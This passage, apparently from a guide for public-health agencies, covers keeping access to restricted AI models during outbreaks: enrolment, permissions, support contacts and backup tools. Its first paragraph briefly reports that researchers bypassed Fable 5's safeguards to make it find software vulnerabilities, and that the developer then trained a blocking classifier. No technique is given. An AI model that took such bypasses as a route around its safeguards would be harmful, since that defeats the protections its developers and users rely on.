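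The interruption stemmed from a cybersecurity concern unrelated to biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and access returned on July 1. A health agency could not have prevented the interruption, however carefully it used the model.

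If Anthropic had known every user's nationality, it could have kept the models available to Americans. That would have helped many US agencies, but foreign nationals on any mixed team would still have lost access. Mixed teams are hard to avoid in international outbreaks, such as the one on the Hondius. Verifying institutions would not have solved the problem, because the order applied to individuals.

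### What an agency can arrange before an outbreak

An agency should enrol as an institution well before it needs access. After it passes the checks for GPT-Rosalind, a verified owner or administrator must still accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorise activation, and someone must give each user the right permissions. In Enterprise workspaces, GPT-6 Rosalind Research is also off during an initial two-week preview unless an administrator enables it.

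Adding people later is much quicker. OpenAI says that role changes in a workspace can take up to five minutes to apply, so an agency can create a group for emergency staff in advance and add people to it when an outbreak begins. It should decide beforehand whether borrowed staff and contractors count as authorised users. Running a few tasks from the agency's own audit will show whether the access works and which laboratory questions the model still blocks.

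The agency also needs a named contact at the supplier who can investigate wrongly blocked requests. Without one, staff have to use general support. OpenAI's support team asks for the product, the workspace, the exact error message, the approximate time and, for the API, the request ID. The agency's software should record these details automatically. Internally, the agency should appoint someone who knows enough science to confirm that a blocked request is legitimate and has the authority to approve a different tool while the supplier investigates.

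A public-health organization will probably have to negotiate emergency access with the supplier, since OpenAI's application terms and support guide describe no faster procedure for outbreaks. They could agree in advance that wider access begins after an event the supplier can verify independently, such as a declaration by the health ministry. The agreement should list the staff and tasks it covers, set an end date and require a review afterwards. It should also name someone at the supplier who can restore a suspended account at night or on a weekend.

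A second tool should come from a different developer, because a suspension or classifier change at one company could affect all its models. Agencies outside the United States or with foreign staff may also want a model that runs on their own computers, even if it is weaker, because another American product may not be enough. The agency should approve the second tool for confidential data and test it on the tasks that the first one blocks. Staff should then use it for some of their routine work, so that they find expired passwords and missing permissions before an outbreak.
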